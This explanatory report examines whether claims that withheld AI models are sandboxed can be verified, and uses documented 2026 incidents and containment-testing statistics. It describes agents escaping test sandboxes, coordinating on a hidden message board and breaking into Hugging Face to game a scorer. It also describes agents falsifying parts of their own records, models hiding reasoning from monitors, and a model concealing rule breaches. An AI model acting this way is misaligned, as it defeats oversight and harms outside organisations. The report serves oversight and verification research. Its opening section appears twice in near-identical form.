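# Can companies and government agencies verify that a withheld AI model is really sandboxed?

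## What does it mean to say that a withheld model is sandboxed?

A withheld model is an AI model that its developer does not offer to the public. Some withheld models stay inside the company, and others go to a short list of outside organisations. The practice became prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that it considered too risky for general release because of the model's skill at breaking into software. In September, OpenAI planned a narrower restriction, releasing its Astra model broadly but at first limiting the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

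People often call a withheld model "sandboxed". In computer security, a sandbox is a computing environment meant to limit what a program running in it can reach and change. When people apply the word to a withheld model, they may also be describing who may use the model, where its files are, and whether other copies exist. These are separate claims about separate machines, and a company can be right about one and wrong about another.

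### Weights, servers and agents

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, whose values come from training. To run the model, a computer converts a piece of text to numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and outputs the next fragment of text. It then adds that fragment to the text and repeats the process. This arithmetic doesn't depend on who owns the computer, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model.

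When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in to its systems in July 2026, commercial providers' safeguards could not distinguish its investigators from attackers. So the company ran GLM 5.2, a model whose weights the Beijing firm Z.ai had published, on its own hardware, which kept its logs within its own systems ([the account]).

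## What does it mean to say that a withheld model is sandboxed?

A withheld model is a trained AI model that its developer does not offer to the public. Some stay inside the company, and others go to a short list of outside organisations. The practice became prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that it considered too risky for general release because the model was skilled at breaking into software. OpenAI took a narrower approach in September, when it planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

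In computer security, a sandbox is an environment meant to limit what a program running in it can reach and change. People often describe withheld models as "sandboxed", but the word has come to also cover who may use the model, where its files are, and whether other copies exist. These are separate claims about separate machines, so a company can be right about one and wrong about another.

### Weights, servers and agents

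A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. To run the model, a computer converts a piece of text to numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and outputs the next fragment of text. It then adds that fragment to the text and repeats the process. This arithmetic doesn't depend on who owns the computer, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model.

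Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, relied on this freedom when it investigated a break-in to its systems in July 2026. Commercial providers' safeguards could not distinguish its investigators from attackers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company instead ran GLM 5.2, a model with freely available weights from the Beijing firm Z.ai, on its own hardware, which kept its logs in-house. However, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a developer can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards once weights are out.

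The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers and never gives them to customers. Customers send text to the servers through an API, an interface that programs use to exchange data over a network, and the servers run the model and send back its answer. Because every request goes through the servers, the developer can check who is asking, keep a log, cut a customer off, and run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the exchanges and can block dangerous ones.

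By itself, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to ordinary software, called a harness, that looks for commands in the model's output, carries them out on a computer and feeds the results back in as new text. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that agents in its research environment had a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. An agent with those tools can do most of what a person at a keyboard can do, which is why it needs a sandbox.

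OpenAI set the network boundary separately from the agent's computer and varied it by task. Some agents were meant to have no internet access, while others could browse a little or fetch packages. The guidance in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is stricter. By default, a sandbox for cybersecurity tests should have no internet access, and its only outside connection should be to the model's API.

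If the sandbox needs a connection to the model, then the model is somewhere else. The sandbox contains the computer that the model operates, while the weights are on another machine, behind other defences. Anthropic made the same separation in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April. Verifiers therefore have to check whether the weights are safe separately from what the agent can reach, even if one of the two defences is perfect.

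### Kept inside, lent out, or under test

Anthropic has no plans to release its "Model 2", but its staff use the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An internal model used this way works close to the things a developer most wants to protect.

Because of that risk, Anthropic held the first usable version of Mythos Preview back from its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a small group tested it. Wider internal use began on 24 February. Anthropic says the most worrying behaviour emerged only after those 24 hours, in monitored everyday use. In November 2026, while staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether future models should stay internal permanently, an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Daily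 Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

Offering a model to selected outside users is a different arrangement. It is often part of a staged release, in which the developer gives a model to successively wider groups and runs checks between the stages. The main safeguard here is the restriction on who can use the model. Those users may face fewer limits than the public does with weaker models. For example, Anthropic monitored its partners' exchanges with Mythos Preview for signs of misuse but did not block them, so that security teams could carry on with legitimate work.

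To learn the most a model can do, developers test it with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version for some of these tests, and OpenAI runs its hacking tests without the classifiers that screen ordinary use. The sandbox matters most during these tests because the model has the fewest other restraints. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the sandbox during such a test and broke into Hugging Face.

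Mythos Preview went through all of this within a few months, so "the model is restricted" can mean different things in different weeks. A further complication arose in June, when Anthropic released one new model in two configurations, Fable 5 for everyone, with safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current pair, Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2, as the same underlying model. The public can use that model, but not with the relevant safeguards lifted, so anyone who wanted to confirm that Mythos 5.2 is restricted would be checking how servers treat different customers, not whether the underlying model is locked away.

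### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of selective access. The company announced the programme on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but in the weeks before the announcement Anthropic had used it to find thousands of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Every major operating system and web browser had some of these flaws. The model found nearly all of them without human steering and also worked out how to exploit many of them.

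Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners. They were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. Over 40 more that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms restricted participants to cybersecurity work, such as scanning their own code for flaws and staging mock attacks on their own systems. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million received. From the start, they could reach the model through Anthropic's own API or the cloud platforms of three partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

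Anthropic withheld the model because the same skills that help software owners find flaws also help attackers find them. It wanted better safeguards first, and planned to test them on a less dangerous model. According to the system card, the decision was not required by the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic chose the restriction, set its terms and could change them, so anyone verifying the restriction would have to start from Anthropic's own description of it.

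On 22 May, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. It also said that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 2 June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding approximately 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, for a total of roughly 200. The new organisations included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining.

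One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In October, the Glasswing members moved into one tier of a broader programme that security professionals can apply to join. For a time, some customers also needed the US government's approval to use Mythos 5.

An outsider could confirm at least part of Anthropic's account. On launch day, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, argued in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but that the caution looked warranted here. Anthropic had described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Willison found a matching fix in OpenBSD's public list of corrections and traced the surrounding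 code back 27 years.

OpenBSD's code is public, so anyone can repeat that check and inspect part of the evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous. Outsiders cannot look up who has the model, however, and the evidence that it was restricted stayed with Anthropic and its partners. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted that Anthropic did not identify the partners or countries it added in June.

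### Four claims in one word

Saying that a withheld model is sandboxed combines claims about access, isolation, custody and completeness. These claims are distinct if each could be false while the others are true.

The access claim is that only users on the developer's list can use the model, and only on the agreed terms. If an employee of a partner company lends a login to a friend, that claim is false, even though every sandbox is still sealed, the weights have not moved, and the developer's inventory of copies is correct. Unauthorised users have in fact gained access to Mythos Preview.

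Isolation concerns what the running model can reach. The Mythos Preview system card describes a test in which isolation failed. An early version of the model was told to try to escape a secured computer and get a message to the researcher in charge. It gained broad internet access from a system that should have reached only a few chosen services, and the researcher learned of this from an unexpected email. The model also posted details of its exploit on obscure public websites without being asked. The failure was almost entirely one of isolation, because the people running the test were authorized to use the model, and Anthropic reported that the model had shown no ability to get at its own weights or at internal systems.

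Custody is the claim that each declared copy of the weights is where the developer says it is, under the protection the developer describes. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) stated that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype involved and blocked its researchers from accessing it. There is no sign that this was untrue. But if someone had skipped the encryption and left the file readable on a server that hundreds of staff accounts could open, only the custody claim would have been false, as long as nobody had yet opened the file. No unauthorised person would have used the model, no agent would be running, and the inventory would still list every copy.

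Completeness is the claim that the model has no copies or uses beyond those the developer has declared. A model under development exists as multiple files. Anthropic, for example, saves snapshots at various points in training and keeps versions with different safeguards. Suppose a team adapts one snapshot for a side project, runs it for its own authorised members on spare machines in a sealed environment, and forgets to register it. The completeness claim is then false, even though everything the developer says about the registered copies is still true.

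Anthropic treats some forms of this as separate risks. Its April risk report on Mythos Preview has chapters on "self-exfiltration", in which a model gets its own weights out, and on "persistent rogue internal deployment", roughly a copy that keeps running inside the company without authorisation.

### Everywhere else, and the whole time

Completeness has a different logical form from the other claims. If D is the set of copies that the developer has declared, then access, isolation and custody are all claims of the form "for every copy in D, such-and-such is true". If D has twelve members, a checker knows which twelve copies to examine and can look at the login records, network rules and storage system for each, although the examination may be difficult and the records may be wrong.

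Completeness has the form "every copy that exists anywhere is in D". A single stray copy refutes it, and no number of well-run data centres confirms it, because the claim is about all the other places. Those places need not be large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive in a coat pocket. (Running such a model takes far more equipment than storing it, so a copy in use is easier to look for than a copy in a drawer.)

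The other claims depend on completeness, the claim that D contains every copy of the model. The public wants to know that no unauthorised person can use the model at all. That follows only if D is complete and access to every copy in it is controlled. A checker who confirms only the access list has checked the copies the developer disclosed, but has not ruled out others.

Verification is also harder because a check happens on one day, while the claims cover months. Glasswing's list of users roughly quadrupled between April and June. Network rules change too. In early April, Anthropic began a security drive that led to a default block on all egress (traffic leaving the network) from its computing clusters. An inspector who had seen those clusters in March could not have vouched for them in August. A sandbox check stays valid for even less time, and Anthropic now wants testers to verify the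 configuration before every evaluation.

The claims also differ in how fully a developer can fix a lapse. It can cancel a stolen login or close a gap in a sandbox, though this won't undo any harm already done. Copied weights are harder to deal with because the developer cannot recall them. If the weights were unprotected for one hour in March, an inspection in June may correctly find the storage system secure while a copy made during that hour exists elsewhere. A custody claim therefore needs an unbroken record from the day the weights were created.

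Internal use of Mythos Preview began six weeks before the model was announced, and some outside pilot users had also tried early versions. A checker who started work at the announcement would have had to rely on the developer's account of this earlier use.

### Lying and being wrong

In the literature on verification, the checker in these examples is called the verifier. It might be an auditor, a government agency or a rival company. If the developer tells the verifier that a sandbox has no internet connection when it does have one, the developer may be lying or may be mistaken.

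As Axios pointed out, Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public while assuring governments that their models pose no unacceptable risk. This gives them a motive to lie, but it isn't evidence that they have, and a developer could instead just leave things out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the company's August risk report moderately good news and praised it for volunteering alarming facts, but on the condition that Anthropic was not quietly omitting the worst. Readers can't tell from the report whether that condition is met, because they see only what the company chose to publish.

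Honest mistakes are better documented. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models, running without safeguards in a test environment set up by an outside firm, got into real computer systems. Someone had mistakenly left the internet connection open. The models had been told in their instructions that there was no internet access, and Anthropic said it had largely relied on the environment being configured correctly. It began investigating only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident earlier that month.

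Errors can also last for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covered an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic itself disclosed in its August report. During that time, a general assurance that the filters were on would have been false, even if the employee who gave it believed it.

Error is better documented than dishonesty, but the public record is not evidence that dishonesty is only a theoretical danger. The record consists largely of failures that companies found and chose to announce, so it would not include a successful lie. Both possibilities therefore need to be addressed.

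The two doubts require different evidence. A developer that is merely mistaken will gladly open its records, and a competent outsider may spot what the staff missed. For example, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined part of an Anthropic risk report using unpublished material, including the company's internal review of the report and some results of its internal monitoring. A reviewer with this access can catch weak reasoning and overconfidence. But because Anthropic supplied the material, the review offers much less protection against a developer that wants to deceive. To guard against deception, a verifier needs evidence that the developer could not have selected or forged.

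Some cases fall between the two. A company's managers can pass on false information in good faith when an employee has falsified it, and the model itself may also be the source. According to the system card, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to conceal it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. If a developer's logs missed such an episode, the developer would give the verifier a false answer while believing it to be true.

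## How have restrictions on withheld models failed so far?

Restrictions on withheld models have failed both to keep people out and to keep agents contained. In April 2026, according to press reports, people not on Anthropic's access list gained access to Mythos Preview. Between May and July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped the environment where OpenAI was training and testing them, and some broke into Hugging Face. In both cases, the public first heard about the failure from someone other than the developer.

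### Outsiders using Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Mythos Preview without permission. They had reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, two weeks earlier, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed source. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

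Anthropic confirmed much less. It told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". On 22 April it added that it had so far detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. In these statements, Anthropic did not say when the access began, how many people had it or whether its own monitoring had detected it. The wording suggests that the company learned of the problem from journalists, though it did not say so.

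The other details come from Bloomberg's reporting, as summarised for Fortune in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member of the group reportedly worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group still had access when the story appeared but had not used the model for cyberattacks. A live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model that day, but it is no evidence of what the group did during the previous two weeks. The claim that it had not used the model for cyberattacks presumably came from the group itself.

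If Anthropic's statements are right, only the access claim failed. None of these reports said that the group had obtained the weights. But a verifier inspecting Anthropic's own systems during those two weeks might have found nothing wrong, because the gap was at a contractor. CBS News reported that Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models. Such vendors need not be members of Project Glasswing, so the published list of partners was not a complete list of who could reach the model.

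David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. As an illustration with invented numbers, if 3,000 people can use a model and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but that doesn't follow, because the forum had a member with inside access and a foreign government may not have had one.

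### OpenAI's agents outside their sandbox

The Hugging Face incident grew out of routine testing. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The models under test included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The prototype, which only a few staff used, caused most of what followed. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared internal service that had flaws.

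The trouble began weeks earlier, during training. OpenAI found that by 26 May, agents had used flaws in the service to reach the internet and had begun leaving messages for one another there, although OpenAI intended them to work separately. An OpenAI team noticed the forbidden internet access and some of the messages at about that time. But the leaders who handled July's security incident did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

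On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The alert may have looked less serious than it was because agents were expected to hack during the test.

The agents kept control of the service for another week, until their traffic crashed it late on 4 July. Responders discovered the full compromise only after the crash. They took the service offline on 5 July and rebuilt it with the known weaknesses fixed. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

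Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level control over several groups of machines. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

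On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity in a part of its research infrastructure that agents were taking over. The alert at first seemed unrelated to the break-in at Hugging Face. But staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced because of the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that the two incidents were probably connected, and told the public on 21 July.

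54 days passed between the agents' first internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to shut the test down. OpenAI's monitoring detected problems several times during that period. A team saw the internet access in May, a tool flagged the activity in June, and responders found a serious compromise in early July, but each time people treated the problem as smaller than it was. If an inspector had asked only whether OpenAI had monitoring, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it did.

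In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported what two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI's tests had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

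The agents were trying to pass the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that were stuck on these tasks hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They believed that the scorer checked how each agent had reached its answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did nothing for their scores. A verifier therefore can't be reassured just because a model has no plan to escape, since these agents escaped as a result of trying too hard at an assigned task.

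Wijk and colleagues also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, an agent had at some point falsified part of its own record to make it look as if it had run a different command, always on a small scale. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs shown to its graders and monitors. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs or different attempts. Either way, anyone checking a sandbox by reading its logs must first establish that the agent could not write to them.

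A smaller failure was that OpenAI's clean-up initially missed a model snapshot. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the prototype's family of models and locking down the weights. On 29 July, they found one more snapshot from the same family, which had been little used, and shut that down too. OpenAI had missed it despite searching its own systems in an emergency, with every reason to be thorough.

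### What the developer's word was worth

In the post that disclosed the break-in, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks run in "a highly isolated environment". OpenAI had designed the environment to be isolated, and there is little reason to doubt that it believed the design worked, although it did not. If its leaders had known that agents could still get out, they would hardly have resumed testing on 7 July. It would also make little sense for OpenAI to enquire with Hugging Face as a customer if it already knew that it was responsible.

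An honest developer's assurance that its sandbox is sealed is barely more informative than a liar's if the developer rarely notices leaks. Suppose the developer always says "isolated" when the sandbox is sealed. When the sandbox leaks, the developer knows about the leak and admits it with probability q, and otherwise says "isolated" in good faith. By Bayes' rule, hearing "isolated" multiplies the odds that the sandbox is sealed by 1/(1 − q). The odds double if the developer would know about half of all leaks, but rise by only 11% if it would know about one in ten. A liar's assurance leaves the odds unchanged because a liar would say "isolated" either way.

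The answer a verifier gets also depends on whom they ask. In late May, members of the team that saw the forbidden internet access could have reported that the isolation was failing. Six weeks later, the leaders who handled July's incident still lacked part of that information. An executive's signed statement covers only what that executive has learned, and the people most likely to sign one often don't work closely with those who read the alerts.

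OpenAI has since expanded the automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It estimates that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The improvement is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after tuning its monitors to find this kind of behaviour, and the next failure may look different. The method also depends on models writing down what they are doing. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests, Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's had.

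### Connections left open at a shared contractor

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which a test environment had an open internet connection. It had found them only by searching old records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search and stopped all hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day they had identified the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April.

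Six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed had led to break-ins at real organisations. Four of the six hit the same organisation, where the model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5, a restricted model, published a malicious software package that stayed on a public registry for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The registry's automated defences removed the package, but neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the activity.

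Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, too rare for spot checks to find reliably. A reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read more than 15,000 for a 50% chance. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

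A further search by Anthropic also found a fourth case of a Claude model getting into outside systems without authorisation, Muncaster (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. Anthropic had by then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and all four cases had occurred in environments built by the same partner, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It is mildly reassuring that such a large search added only one case, but how reassuring depends on how often the scan misses incidents, which an outsider can't tell from the total.

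Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox software to reach external resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organisation during a hacking test run with Irregular, the contractor that had also built the environments in Anthropic's July cases. Fortune (2026) credited The Information, a technology news outlet, with breaking the story, which Meta then confirmed. An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed and did not involve a sandbox escape, according to The News.

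The Anthropic and Meta cases both came from one faulty set-up at a shared contractor, so they should not count as independent failures. The same set-up could have affected any other client that used it. Hiring a contractor to run tests is supposed to give a developer an outside check, but in these cases containment failed in the contractor's own environment.

It's unclear how long Meta's incident went unnoticed. On 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to request a time-stamped account of when Meta first detected the activity and when it told the victim. It also asked whether any other Meta model had ever gained unauthorised access to the internet or to outside systems.

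On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so no barrier had failed, and even a perfect check of the network settings would have found nothing wrong.

### The incident OpenAI did not announce

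On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The activity dated from mid-May. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history, and OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

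Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had considered the wiki incident similar to examples of misbehaviour it had already published. OpenAI added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such events, and it promised a framework. The explanation may well be honest, since OpenAI had published some early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. But it means the public list of incidents depended on a company's private judgement about which ones were worth mentioning.

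On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been active on more sites than people had believed. At Vanderbilt University, a public statistics page showed that agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. They had also left one user's access key in a log that anyone could read. OpenAI had earlier acknowledged that its agents had targeted other sites in less serious ways, but it had given details only of the attack on Hugging Face.

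### Reports about newer models

These incidents mostly involved models from the first half of 2026. For the stronger models developers have built since, outsiders have little evidence beyond testimony. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that rapid advances had made the models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors.

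The sources were anonymous, and "difficult to contain" could mean anything from an escape to a model that often ignores its instructions. But their account is harder to dismiss because it came from two dozen people rather than one, and the companies did not deny its substance. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and its spokesperson said the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow more security work.

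The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic's remark. OpenAI's prototype was about as restricted as a model in use can be, with a few internal users and no planned release. Its agents still broke into another company's servers, without anyone outside OpenAI gaining access to the model.

### Failures missing from the count

Every case described here became public because someone found it and someone disclosed it. The route was different almost every time.

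| Failure | When it began | Who made it public first | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders used Mythos Preview | 7 April | Bloomberg | 2 weeks |
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | April, for the earliest | Anthropic | 3 months or more, for the earliest |
| OpenAI's agents wrote on a German wiki | Mid-May | Outside researchers | Almost 4 months |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | 5 days, and 10 until OpenAI named its models |
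| Meta's model entered a company's systems | Unknown | The Information | Unknown |

The break-in at Hugging Face, a technology company whose security team caught the intruder, became public fastest. Two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing and might never have known if OpenAI's disclosure had not prompted Anthropic to search. The wiki posts surfaced because the site kept a public edit history. If the victims had been less watchful or the site had kept no history, these events might be missing from the table.

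The number of disclosed incidents is a poor way to compare developers. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more failures than one that searches none, and will look worse if it publishes them. People outside the companies also can't calculate a failure rate from disclosed incidents, because they don't know how many failures went unnoticed or unreported.

The bias is probably greatest for custody and completeness. Almost all the known incidents left traces on somebody else's computers, where a victim, a researcher or a journalist could find them. None involved stolen weights. But a thief who copies weights and keeps quiet leaves no outside victim to report it, so the lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none has happened.

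## Can testing show that a sandbox holds?

An experiment might give a failure rate, which disclosed incidents can't. In a containment test, a developer puts an agent in a sandbox, tells it to get out, and counts how often it succeeds. One escape is enough to prove that the sandbox doesn't hold. If the agent never escapes, the test shows only that a particular model, with a particular budget and set-up, didn't get out in a certain number of attempts.

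*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a public test built by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They put a container, a common lightweight type of sandbox, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is harder to escape. They left a known weakness in the container and placed a file outside it. An AI agent inside the container knows it is supposed to escape but not which weakness is there, and it succeeds if it reads the file. The virtual machine is meant to contain any agent that gets out of the container.

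Anthropic's November 2025 model, Opus 4.5, escaped in about half of its attempts on the test's 18 tasks, but never on the hardest ones. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months later, escaped at least once in five tries on every task. In each of its 14 failed attempts, it crashed the sandbox. Mythos Preview had 40 times as many tokens per attempt, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the models.

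These results measure the models and can't show whether a developer's own sandbox holds, because the researchers planted the weaknesses. To check a developer's isolation claim, a verifier would need to run agents in a faithful copy of the developer's sandbox with nothing planted. The benchmark also leaves out zero-days, flaws that nobody knows about yet, and OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through one. Even the benchmark's designers missed some gaps at first, and models reached the file by four unintended routes during development.

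### What a clean record allows

Suppose that every run has the same probability p of ending in an escape, and that the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no escape in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

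After n clean runs, the upper bound on the escape rate is about 3/n, so 300 clean runs give a bound of 1%. Across 20,000 agents, a plausible number for a test like OpenAI's in July, a 1% rate would mean an expected 200 escapes. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 clean runs can't rule out 1%. Getting the bound below one expected escape in 20,000 runs takes more than 60,000 clean runs, because 3/n must be less than 1/20,000.

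That standard is still fairly lax. If escapes average one per 20,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape among 20,000 agents is about 63%. Showing that this chance is at most 5% would take roughly 1.2 million clean runs.

Money isn't the main obstacle, since many of the shorter attempts that Marchand and colleagues ran cost about $1 each, and 60,000 of them would cost about $60,000. But success rates rose with the number of tokens an agent could use, and Marchand and colleagues warn that a sandbox may still have a flaw even if no agent escapes at a given token budget. OpenAI similarly found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they could work. Test runs therefore have to be as long as real ones, which makes them more expensive.

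The formula also assumes that the tester notices every escape. If the tester notices only a fraction d of them, the bound rises to 3/(dn), so a tester who misses half of all escapes can rule out only rates above 2% after 300 apparently clean runs. A planted file makes an escape easy to see, but an agent in a real sandbox may get out somewhere nobody is watching. Monitoring can also have gaps. A METR researcher who spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses.

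### When agents share what they find

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Agents on OpenAI's July message board developed a universal method of cheating on the test within four hours, according to Wijk and colleagues. When one agent later found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others were using it within hours.

Suppose again that each of 20,000 agents has a one-in-20,000 chance of finding a way out alone. The chance that at least one succeeds is still about 63%. But if that agent tells 700 others, there may be 701 escapes instead of one. The chance of a first escape also rises if agents can combine partial findings. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone.

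A test that runs agents one at a time can't detect this. The tester has to run the whole group together, and each group counts as a single run. It would take about 60 runs without an escape to put an upper limit of 5% on the chance of an escape by the group. With 20,000 agents in each group, those runs would again take 1.2 million agents.

Runs can affect one another even when they are days or weeks apart. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up July's message board had trained while earlier agents were using a similar one. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. A verifier who wants independent runs would need to remove such material after each run and check what the model had learned in training.

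### Why a pass expires

A sandbox that holds one model may not hold the next. OpenAI reported that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and broke out of the browser's sandbox. A developer with a new model therefore always relies on a sandbox tested only with weaker models. Putting one sandbox inside another makes the first trial safer, but nobody has tested the outer sandbox with the new model either.

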